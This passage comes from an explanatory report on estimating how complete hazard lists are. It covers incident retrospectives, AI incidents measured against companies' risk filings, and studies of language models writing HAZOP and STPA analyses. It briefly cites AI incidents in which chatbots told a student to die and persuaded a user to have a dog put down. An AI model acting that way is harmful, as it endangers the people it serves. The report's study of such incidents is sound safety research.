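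Other estimators allow each hazard its own chance of detection. Schmitz and Rahmann describe two jackknife estimators. The first adds *f1* to the number found, and the second adds 2 × *f1* − *f2*, where *f2* is the number of kinds seen twice. For the ten runs that produced 60 hazards, these give 78 and 87, ignoring small corrections for the number of lists, while Chao2 gives 76. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests on simulated and real data, no method was best for every population. Simple methods that rely on items seen once tended to give low estimates when the items varied greatly in frequency and the sample was small. It therefore makes sense to publish several estimates and to treat a wide spread between them as a warning.

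Choosing models that work differently also helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models from 20 providers put their answers together. They based the measure on how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses to the same request when it compressed them together. Groups of five models that differed most on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. How often all five models fail together matters more for hazard lists, and that fell by only 0.39 questions per 100. Tieman and Markou suggest that the benefit is modest partly because current models differ so little. The measure needs no answer key, so evaluators could choose their models before anyone has written a reference list.

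Using different methods and adding human teams should help more than adding another model. A model that fills in an STPA grid and a team that runs a HAZOP miss hazards for different reasons, and a nurse knows things that are not in the prompt. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creativity tests resembled each other much more than people's did. If the same is true of hazard lists, a model's list would share fewer omissions with a human team's list than with another model's.

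A human list can also test the estimate from repeated runs. Suppose a team lists 40 hazards for the robot, and 25 of them are among the model's 60. Together, the team and the model have found 75 hazards, just one fewer than the total of 76 that Chao2 estimated from the model's runs alone. Comparing the two lists gives an estimated total of 60 × 40 ÷ 25 = 96. That estimate could be too high if the team and the model tend to find very different hazards, or too low if they overlook the same ones. But it would be hard to still believe that 76 was close to the total. An evaluator with only the ten runs could still report that the model would probably list at least 16 more hazards if it kept answering the same prompt.

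## Checking lists against what later went wrong

An accident can reveal a hazard that every team and every model overlooked, which comparing lists cannot do. In an incident retrospective, reviewers check whether an old hazard list contained what later went wrong. The score is the share of incidents that were already on the list, which Suokas called validity.

### How a retrospective works

The evaluator first picks a date and uses the list as it stood then. People often add a hazard to a list after it has hurt someone, so using the current version would give credit for foresight that nobody had. What the list covers must also be set down in writing by that date. Otherwise, whoever wrote the list can excuse any miss as out of scope.

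The evaluator then collects incidents in which the harm began after the freeze. The start date is easy to get wrong because databases often record an incident long after the harm began. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with companies' earlier risk warnings. Where they knew both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date in the database was 117 days. Using the later date made it look as if companies had warned of another 106 incidents in advance, because the companies had published new warnings in the meantime. If a language model wrote the list, the evaluator also has to exclude incidents that were in the model's training data.

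Finally, the evaluator matches each incident with the list and sorts the results. For the home-care robot, they might look like this:

| Result | Example | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | The lift stops halfway and the woman falls | The safeguard failed, or nobody built one |
| Listed but dismissed | The robot keeps suggesting video calls, which the team had rated as negligible, and the woman becomes distressed | The team misjudged the severity or likelihood |
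| Outside the boundary | A cleaner hurts his back moving the robot, but the analysis covered only standing up | The team drew the boundary too narrowly |
| Absent | The oxygen tube catches on the robot's arm | The team's search missed it |

Suppose there are 20 incidents: 12 were listed and kept, 3 were listed but dismissed, 2 were outside the analysis's boundary and 3 were absent from the list. The list contained 15 of the 20, or 75%. Leaving out the two outside the boundary gives 15 of 18, or 83%. Counting the dismissed hazards as misses instead gives 12 of 20, or 60%. The 83% is the fairest measure of how well the team searched. But a care home deciding whether to trust the whole analysis should care more about the 60%, because a hazard the team dismissed is about as dangerous to a patient as one it never thought of.

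### The process industry's record

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, write that studies of this kind commonly find analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. They name none of these studies in their abstract. Suokas and Pyy's 55% and Suokas's 71% for HAZOP are somewhat higher, so "half" is best read as an expert judgement that could easily be off by 20 points.

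Accident investigations explain individual misses better than they measure how common misses are. Kaszniak, who worked at the US Chemical Safety Board, drew on its investigations of chemical accidents in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009). He argues that companies keep misapplying hazard analysis, which leaves hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". An unappreciated hazard may be on the list but rated too low. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, add that many accidents followed scenarios that nobody had thought of in the original analysis. But because the board investigates accidents, its files contain little about the hazards that an analysis caught in time.

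Two larger collections of incidents give figures below half. According to *Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore oil and gas in the United States, found that failures in hazard identification contributed to 13% of 1,443 incidents. Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, built a database of 1,000 major incidents and judged the HAZOP absent or unsatisfactory in 38% of them.

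These figures measure different things. An accident can be missing from the hazard list and still be recorded as operator error or corrosion, so the 13% is probably too low as an estimate of misses. Duguid's 38% combines plants that had a poor HAZOP with plants that had none, and the plants with none provide no evidence about how complete lists are.

Duguid's figure also seems to depend on hindsight. It was 60% for incidents between 1940 and 1969, when HAZOP hardly existed. If the category recorded only whether a plant had done a HAZOP, the figure for those years would be close to 100%. Duguid must have been judging, at least in part, whether a good HAZOP would have caught the problem, which is much easier after the problem has caused an explosion.

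The trend is more informative than the level. The share fell to 40% in the 1970s and to 27% in 2000–2005. After the 1970s, it fell from 40% to 15% in the petroleum industry but only from 45% to 43% in the chemical industry. Duguid takes this contrast as a sign of how effective HAZOP can be. That is plausible, but the petroleum industry may have done more HAZOPs without each one becoming more complete.

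The Process Improvement Institute is more confident about good HAZOPs. It says that when a team meets all the institute's conditions, the accidents that do occur can be found in the HAZOP report. If so, most accidents at such plants come from known hazards whose safeguards failed, and a longer list would not have prevented them. But the conditions are so demanding that, after an accident that was not in the report, an investigator can nearly always find a condition the team did not meet, and the HAZOP then no longer counts as good.

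### Do most misses come from start-up, shutdown and maintenance?

The same consultancy blames most missed scenarios on teams that analyse only normal operation. Tew and Bridges (2017) write in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. Both work for the consultancy, which is also the source of the claim that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation.

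Duguid's database provides a partial outside check. In 45% of its incidents, the plant was not in normal operation, though elsewhere in the same paper he says "over half". Both figures are well below 70%, but they are still high for periods that take up little of a plant's life. If a plant spends a tenth of its time starting up, shutting down or under maintenance, and 45% of its incidents happen then, an incident is about seven times as likely in an hour of that work as in an hour of normal operation.

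But the share of accidents is not the share of misses. Let *f* be the share of accidents that happen outside normal operation, *m1* the chance that the list missed such an accident, and *m2* the chance that it missed one in normal operation. Most misses come from outside normal operation if

*m1* ÷ *m2* > (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

With Duguid's 45%, the right-hand side is about 1.2, so the claim holds if analysts are at least 1.2 times as likely to miss an accident during start-up, shutdown or maintenance as one during normal operation. That condition is easily met if Tew and Bridges are even roughly right about the 10%.

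One pattern in Duguid's data is evidence against the claim. If HAZOPs had been removing the hazards of normal operation and ignoring the rest, the share of incidents outside normal operation should have risen as HAZOPs spread, but it was 50% in the 1970s and 47% in 2000–2005. This evidence is weak because better operating procedures could have offset the rise. The claim is probably true of chemical plants, but the often-repeated figure of 70% to 80% needs a better source than one consultancy.

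### What hospital incident reports add

Hospitals should be good places to check a list of harms against what went wrong, because staff report many small incidents and nobody has to wait years for a disaster. In the clearest example, neither of the London trust's two teams had listed omitted doses, the most common failure in the trust's own incident reports.

This omission is a single hazard, compared with the 50 failures on each list, but it is the largest possible omission when measured by incidents. A retrospective always measures by incidents, so a long list can score very badly because of one missing entry, and a short list of common hazards can score very well.

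The teams could also have avoided the omission by reading the reports first. Failing to do so may be common. A 2025 article from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists insufficient documentation of previous incidents among ten common misses in process hazard analyses. Pasman and Rogers describe a method that searches accident databases for scenarios that fit the plant under study, so that analysts can add them. This is sensible practice, but a team that has used an incident to write its list can no longer use that incident to test the list.

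### AI incidents and warnings to investors

Allmendinger and colleagues carried out a retrospective on AI systems, using companies' regulatory filings as the hazard lists. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their important risks in annual and quarterly filings, and many now include risks from AI. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved.

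Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labelled each incident and each relevant passage with one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (κ = 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages). An incident counted as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned the same type of risk.

For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. In its filings, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had mentioned the first type of risk but not the second.

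For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after.

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. In another 99 incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk only afterwards. In a test of foresight these count as misses too, which brings the total to 1,049, or 55% of incidents.

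Coverage depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures, a group that includes errors, false information and security attacks. For social harms such as disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power, the share was 2%. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 62% of system failures and 1% of social harms.

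To see whether chance could explain this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. The shuffled data gave match rates of 54% for system failures and 29% for social harms. So the 62% for system failures is only 8 points higher than a company would get by disclosing many risks in general. The 1% for social harms is a much stronger finding, since it is far below the 29% expected by chance.

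### How the matching rule changes the result

The researchers repeated the comparison with two looser rules. Under one, they counted any warning from the same broad domain (there are seven), and under the other, they counted any mention of any harm from AI.

| Matching rule | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
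| Same broad domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Most of the fall from 98% to 58% occurs because the middle rule counts a warning that a chatbot might be inaccurate as a warning of damage to the information ecosystem. No matching rule could lower the 26% in the last row, because those incidents involved companies whose filings had disclosed no harm from AI.

A stricter rule for what counts as covered would move the result the other way. Two language models checked 94 of the incidents that filings had covered both before and after. One model judged that in 46 cases the passage described the harm for the same kind of system, such as a Tesla warning about fatal accidents that matched a crash with its Autopilot engaged. The same model judged 43 passages to be only general statements, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", which had counted as covering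 a chatbot that made things up in long conversations. It judged the other 5 to be mismatches.

For the same incidents and filings, the covered share falls from 44.5% to about 22% if only specific passages count, assuming the sample is typical, and rises to 71% if any AI harm counts.

### Why the filings are a poor measure of foresight

The law requires these filings to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, not every possible harm, so a company can properly leave out a danger to the public that it knows about. Amazon had disclosed the risk type in advance for only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size.

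Many of these misses could be outside the list's boundary, and some could be hazards that the company had considered and dismissed. The study cannot separate either kind from hazards that nobody at the company thought of. It does show how much a list's intended readers can affect what it includes. A language model asked to "list the risks to our company" may well leave out the same social harms, even if it would have named them in answer to a different question.

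The filings also show that a list can score better without any improvement in foresight. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have learned something, but mostly not from their own accidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of risk, only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Most of these new disclosures came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when many companies added AI warnings at around the same time.

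Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which companies' risk warnings were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 that led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. A retrospective rewards this behaviour because it measures only coverage and does not penalise warnings about things that never happen. Evaluators therefore have to judge precision separately.

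The sample also leaves out 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents because they involved no company registered with the SEC. This excludes OpenAI, which appeared in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Malicious use made up 43% of all incidents but 8% of those matched to a registered company, often because the records named no company. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the overall percentages mostly describe those five.

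### Testing a ranking of security risks

A list can contain the right hazards and still put them in the wrong order. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in software built on language models, and many organisations use it to decide what to defend against first. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, published the 2026 edition in August. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help to lead the project, tested the expert vote behind that edition.

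About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into the same 20 categories, corrected the counts for the models' estimated error rates, and ranked the risks by how often they occurred. Their ranking agreed only weakly with the practitioners' (κ = 0.20), and the 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be no better than chance.

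| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads) | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (an attacker corrupts what an AI agent remembers) | 4 | 16 |
| Exploiting the connections between a model and its tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Deliberate use of a model as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson offer a reason for each gap. Developers actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer attacks succeed and get recorded in a database. Memory poisoning and attacks on tool connections are too new to have produced many reports. The two risks that rank higher in the incident data include many deepfakes, which experts may not regard as a weakness in a language model.

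In the first three cases, the experts' ranking seems the better guide to what needs defending. A low incident count for prompt injection doesn't justify relaxing the defences that may be keeping it low. For misinformation, the evidence is too poor to show which ranking is the better guide, because the categories overlap. A deepfake video that spreads a political lie could be counted under misinformation, weaponised use or a third category for attacks through images and sound. The published ranking gave the expert vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

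The measurement is unreliable. The models' category choices were right 93% of the time for prompt injection but only 13% of the time for one category of attacks on databases. A single reviewer, the project's author, checked 1,200 incidents and overruled the models on 553.

This tested the ranking and provides little evidence about coverage, since both rankings contained the same 20 risks. The incidents also happened before the list was published, so the experts may have known about many of them when they voted. About 38% of the 1,200 checked incidents fitted none of the 20 categories, which is the nearest thing to a coverage figure. Many of these incidents involved systems such as facial recognition or hiring tools, which a list about language models was not meant to cover.

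### Hazards that leave no incident

Prompt injection is an example of a general problem. When people find and fix a hazard, it causes fewer accidents, so the hazards they missed cause a larger share of the accidents that remain.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, each of which would cause one accident if nobody acted. The list contains 80 of them, and the resulting safeguards prevent three quarters of those accidents. That leaves 20 accidents from listed hazards and 20 from unlisted ones, and a retrospective would find that the list had missed half. In general, if *c* is the list's coverage and *e* is the share of accidents that safeguards prevent,

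share of accidents that were on the list = *c* × (1 − *e*) ÷ [*c* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)]

So if the finding that HAZOPs identify only half of the important scenarios comes from accidents, their actual coverage could still be 80%. Better safeguards make a list look less complete because they prevent more of the accidents that were on it. This problem doesn't affect a retrospective on a list that nobody acted on, such as one that a language model wrote as an experiment.

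Reporting can bias the result in the opposite direction. If a care home's incident form has a box for each hazard on the list, staff may report every fall but rarely report accidents that have no box. In the example, suppose staff report all 20 accidents from listed hazards and only 5 of the other 20. The list then appears to have contained 20 of the 25 things that went wrong, or 80%. The two biases happen to cancel out here, but evaluators seldom know the size of either.

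Public databases of AI incidents also have gaps. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from two of the databases that Allmendinger and colleagues later used. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. Harms that develop over months or years, such as the loss of critical thinking or damage to the climate, are therefore unlikely to appear. In the home-care robot example, the databases would include a fall but not the woman's legs growing weaker over a year because the robot does the lifting.

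The databases also depend on the press. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases favour large, English-speaking companies and the harms that journalists write about. A list that concentrates on dramatic failures will do well when checked against them, even if it omits all the harms that develop slowly.

Even deciding what counts as harm can take some guessing. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers treated the decision as a mistake that had seriously harmed the user.

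### Hindsight in matching

Someone who knows how an accident happened can usually find an entry on the list that seems to predict it. After the oxygen tube catches on the robot's arm, "collision with equipment" may look like a match, though nobody who read it beforehand would have thought of the tube.

One remedy is for the evaluator to ask whether a designer who took the entry seriously would have added a safeguard that could have prevented the incident. This is a stricter test than whether the entry describes the incident. For example, a designer worried about collisions might have slowed the arm down, but that would not have kept the tube out of its way.

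Another check is to mix in decoys, which are real incidents from systems that the list was not about. If the matchers accept 30% of the decoys, the entries are too broad or the matchers too generous, and a validity of 70% is much less impressive than it looks. The shuffled risk types in the study of company filings served a similar purpose. It also helps if the matchers do not know who wrote the list, particularly when a retrospective compares people's lists with an AI's.

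### When there are no misses

Suppose a care home records 30 incidents in the robot's first year, and all 30 were on the frozen list. The estimated miss rate is zero, but 30 incidents cannot rule out a fairly high one. Let *p* be the true chance that an incident is missing from the list. If the incidents are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* incidents is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The largest miss rate still compatible with the data, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately

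*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 30 incidents, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. It takes 300 incidents without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%. The rule applies only when there are no misses at all. With 2 misses in 30, the estimate is about 7% and the upper limit is about 20%.

Independence is hard to satisfy. If 25 of the 30 incidents are falls caused by the same faulty battery, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 25, and the limit should be based on 6 incidents. For so few incidents, the exact calculation gives a limit of 39%. The same applies to a series of crashes involving one company's driver-assistance software.

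The limit also applies to incidents, not hazards. At most about one in ten future incidents should come as a surprise, as long as the robot, its users and the way staff report incidents stay the same. The list could still omit a hundred rare hazards, including the one that would do the most damage. A fire that happens once in 10,000 robot-years will almost certainly not be among the first 30 incidents.

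Studying near misses is a faster way to collect evidence, though small upsets may have different causes from disasters. Pasman and Rogers recommend learning from near misses to find scenarios that the original analysis overlooked, and new ones that appear as the system changes. Operators who have never seen the list can't tell that a near miss was missing from it, and Pasman and Rogers point out that plant operators usually have little insight into their own plant's HAZOP results, and sometimes no access to them.

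## How language models produce hazard lists and how they have scored

Language models write hazard lists quickly. Liang and Sin, in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a program that fills in about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. They relied on experts' opinions of the results because few industrial HAZOPs are available to use as a reference list. Much of the research in this area has the same problem. Anyone with some knowledge of a plant can judge whether a listed hazard is plausible, but measuring coverage requires someone to write a second list for comparison.

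### Open prompts

The simplest way to get a list is to name the system and ask what could go wrong. Qi, Zhao and colleagues came close to this in one version of an early test, described in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). They gave ChatGPT little more than the words "AEB System" (automatic emergency braking) and "STPA Method". In other versions, human analysts and ChatGPT exchanged results several times. The researchers compared the results with analyses that human experts had already published, one for the braking system and one for a system that manages electricity demand. They looked at how comprehensive the results were, which is close to coverage, and how pertinent, which is closer to precision.

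They concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but that people working closely with it might do better than people alone. With prompts written specifically for STPA, ChatGPT's answers were more relevant but also tended to be more conservative and less comprehensive. One possible reason is that a narrow prompt removes unusual items, including ones nobody else would have thought of.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone. ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive, but both models failed to analyze the system as a whole and to follow up on their earlier answers, so a hazard identified in one step could be missing from the next.

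### Prompts about the people affected

Another approach is to ask about one affected person at a time. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3, an early language model, to list an AI system's stakeholders, meaning everyone it might affect. The program paired each stakeholder with each type of error the system could make and wrote the start of a short story for each pair. In one, the reader is a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and the text ends with "you may be harmed because". GPT-3 and paid crowd workers then completed each story three times.

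This produced 4,113 answers for five uses of AI, and the researchers judged only 7% of them not meaningful. An answer counted as meaningful if it made sense, described a harm and fitted the scenario, so this was a test of plausibility.

The study also allows a rough estimate of how much of the crowd's list GPT-3 covered. The researchers sorted the harms into more than 50 kinds and counted how many kinds each source found per stakeholder. The overlap is the crowd's count plus GPT-3's count, minus the count for the two combined. For the system that checks workplace messages, this is 13.67 + 14.08 − 19.17 = 8.58 kinds of harm, or 63% of what the crowd found.

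| Use of AI | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together | GPT-3's coverage of the crowd's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking workplace messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 63% |
| Moderating online content | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 60% |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 59% |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 76% |
| Deciding on loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 62% |

These percentages are close to the share of each other's hazards that human teams often find. But the kinds of harm are broad (one is "loss of privacy"), which makes matches easy, and both sources answered the same questions about the same stakeholders, which GPT-3 had listed. If GPT-3 had left out the applicant's family, neither source would have had a story about them.

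A more recent tool, *ECHO* (2025), pairs each stakeholder with each type of AI bias. People and language models then answer multiple-choice questions about the harm, with options based on an existing classification. These options make the answers easy to compare, but steer them towards kinds of harm that somebody has already named.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) runs a longer chain of prompts beside the screen where a developer writes instructions for an AI application. The model suggests ways people might use the application, then who each use would affect, then how it might harm them. Developers can edit the suggestions and add their own. On average, developers listed about four more harms with the tool than with a written guide to anticipating harms.

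That number includes harms that the model wrote and the developer accepted, so it partly reflects how willing developers were to accept suggestions. A second result is more convincing. Developers listed harms without help before and after using the tool, for two similar applications. Those who had used the tool found 2.4 more harms the second time, while those who had used the guide found about the same number as before.

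Seven raters judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe than the others. But the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (κ was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so their ratings could easily have missed a real difference. The developers disagreed too, for example about whether a maths tutoring app harms students who don't use it and feel left behind. Wang and colleagues had no reference list to compare against, so their study shows that developers listed more harms, but not how many they still missed.

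### Starting from past incidents

The same tool searches a database of AI incidents for news articles that resemble the developer's instructions. For the maths tutor, it found articles about chatbots that make things up, which some developers considered too general to be useful. They rated this feature lower than the others. *RiskLens* (2026) describes another tool, BLIP, which summarises the undesirable consequences of technologies from online articles so that researchers can look beyond those they already know.

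*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build new scenarios from elements of past incidents, using reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others had voluntarily sent to NASA. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as an emergency landing. In one version of the method, a search program then looks for combinations of causes that resemble past events without repeating them, and a language model turns each combination into a story.

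The search program ranks combinations with precedents higher. Take an emergency landing with two possible causes, icing and darkness. The pair scores 2 if each cause, and the two together, have occurred with that outcome before, and 1 if each has occurred with it but never both together. A cause that has never occurred with an emergency landing adds nothing to the score. The method can therefore find new combinations of known causes, but it ranks a new cause last. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge this and define "novel" as a combination that nobody has listed before, rather than an unknown type of failure.

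They tested each scenario by finding the most similar real report among those they had held back. This measures plausibility, since a scenario scores well if something like it has happened. To measure coverage, the evaluator would instead look for the generated scenario most similar to each real report, and count the reports with no close match. The real reports would still be an incomplete reference list, because people who die in a crash don't send in reports.

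### Filling every slot

STPA replaces one open question with many small ones. Suppose three controllers can command the home-care robot: its own software, the woman who lives with it and her carer. Each can give four commands, to start lifting, stop lifting, lower the woman into her chair and move the robot. With four types of unsafe control action, that makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 cells. These are the four for the software's command to start lifting:

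| Type of unsafe action | Possible hazard |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give the command | The woman has begun to stand and gets no support |
| The software gives it when it causes a hazard | The robot lifts while her oxygen tube is caught on its arm |
| The software gives it too early, too late or out of order | The robot lifts before her feet are on the floor |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot stops with her halfway up |

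Tetteh and colleagues built a program that would make a language model deal with all 48. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) argues that STPA suits language models because it is a closed task. The analyst supplies a diagram of who controls what, and the method provides a systematic prompt for each step.

Suppose the woman's daughter can give the same four commands from a phone app, but whoever drew the diagram didn't know about it. The full grid should have had 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. The program reports 48 of 48 cells filled, or 100%, when the analysis has considered 48 of 64, or 75%. The output would not reveal the gap, because the grid would look the same if the app did not exist. The analysis also omits conflicts between the daughter and the carer, such as one starting a lift while the other is moving the robot.

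A filled cell can also be incomplete, because it counts as filled once the model has written down one scenario. The wrong moment for the robot to lift could be when the oxygen tube is caught, when the dog is under the woman's feet or when she has just fainted.

In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton asked Bard, an early Google chatbot, to map how an English hospital carries out emergency CT scans. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) divides work into functions and studies how variations in one affect the others. Bard listed eight functions, from requesting the scan to reporting on it, but left out moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner.

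FRAM describes each function by six aspects, such as its timing and the resources it needs. Eight functions therefore have 48 aspects to fill in, and Bard could have filled in all of them without including a function for the patient's journey. The analyst noticed the gap and told Bard, which added three functions: requesting the transfer, assigning a porter and transporting the patient. One of the researchers already knew how the hospital handled these scans. A current model might well include the porter, but even a better model can't fill in the aspects of a function it has left out.

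It makes sense for people to check a model's description of the system before the model lists hazards. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a tool that works this way. A language model first turns a short account of the system into a fuller description and a set of requirements, which engineers review. The model suggests hazards only after this review, using safety documents that the tool retrieves.

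In a limited manufacturing case, the tool found better hazards than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than a workshop, but it "still falls short of expert-only completeness". This shortfall is fairly discouraging because the tool combined structure, retrieval and human review. One limited case can't show how large the shortfall would be elsewhere.

### Lists that look better than they are

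*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same engineering drawing and had each complete a whole HAZOP worksheet. Precision, the share of scenarios that were valid, was only 19% to 37%. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, with 34 per worksheet. At those rates, between 7 and 13 of them would be valid, and an engineer would have to pick them out.

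The same study reports that all four models scored above 86% for similarity to a worksheet by experts. This is easy to mistake for coverage, particularly as the score is an F1, the usual way to combine precision and coverage:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

But if only 37% of a model's scenarios are valid, its F1 for finding the right scenarios can't be higher than 2 × 0.37 × 1 ÷ 1.37, or 54%, even with perfect coverage. The 86% must therefore measure something else, most likely text similarity, which can be high even when the hazards differ because HAZOP worksheets share much of their vocabulary. Lee and colleagues also found that the models mostly proposed procedures as safeguards, with little variety.

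An older study found the opposite pattern: almost every item was plausible, but whole categories were missing. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) gave GPT-4 514 descriptions of AI technologies from news articles and asked for one negative impact of each. They rated 99% of the answers very plausible. When they compared the answers with ten categories of impact from news coverage, they found none in two of the categories: problems with AI-generated content, and the safety of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars.

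GPT-4 covered eight of the ten categories, or 80%. The two it missed made up only 3% of the impacts in the news sample, so its coverage weighted by frequency was 97%. A more serious gap may be the governance of AI, which accounted for about 37 of the 514 impacts in the news sample and only 4 of GPT-4's. Two smaller models covered all ten categories, but the researchers had trained them on news articles from the same collection. The prompt also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because a model that may name only one impact will tend to choose an obvious one. A request for ten might have filled the gaps.

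Several recent studies have looked at coverage directly. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, presented at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) guided a language model through a HAZOP of a portable system for producing drinking water, using several steps and worked examples. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers see a role for AI in the early stages of hazard identification, but advise caution. As with any review, experts who read a worksheet may not think of what it omits.

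At the same symposium, Seldon (2025) presented *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, a study with a stronger design that compared models' hazard analyses with those of experienced engineers. Seldon also concluded that models should assist engineers, not replace them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested models on 404 laboratory scenarios and found them far from reliable enough for safe use in a lab.

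The clearest coverage figures for a 2026 model still come from Yao and colleagues' simulated homes, where GPT-5.5 found 31% of the hazards under the strict matching rule and 52% under the loose one. The models had to explore the rooms and recognise objects by sight, so they probably missed some hazards they would have thought of if they had seen them. A model working from a written description might do better.

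### SAFARI's high and low scores

*SAFARI* tested nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on hazard analyses from industrial car projects. Each model took the test twice, making 18 runs in total. Both runs included the same three worked examples, and one added an instruction to write out its reasoning first. A model judge gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

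The models named the people at risk very well, scoring between 0.94 and 1.00 in 16 of the 18 runs, but no run scored above 0.20 for describing the chain of events that leads to the accident. If a mark of 1 became 0 and a mark of 5 became 1, a score of 0.20 is an average mark of 1.8 out of 5. It does not mean that one chain in five was correct.

A model can score well on naming the people at risk by doing little more than copying, because the prompt already states which other road users are present and whether the car has a driver. The low score may be partly unfair. In the example of the car that hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead on a downhill road, the paper's summary of the scenario gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope. If the full prompt didn't mention it either, the model lost marks for omitting information it didn't have. Leaving out the distance was still an error, since the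 model had been given it.

*SAFARI* measures how closely a model's description agrees with the experts', not coverage or precision. It doesn't test whether a model can discover hazards, because every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, and the prompt supplies both the malfunction and the resulting hazard. A model could get a perfect score without ever mentioning brake failure.

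The models also had to rate each risk, and writing out their reasoning made their ratings worse. The car industry's safety standard has a bottom category for risks that need no special safety measures. Of the cases that experts had rated higher, models put 15% in this category without written reasoning and 41% with it. On a real project, those hazards would be on the list but nobody would have to act on them. The models were especially poor at judging whether a driver could still avoid the accident. A simple set of rules, based on whether there was a driver and how far away the other road user was, did better than 13 of the 18 runs.

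### Hazards that come from a combination

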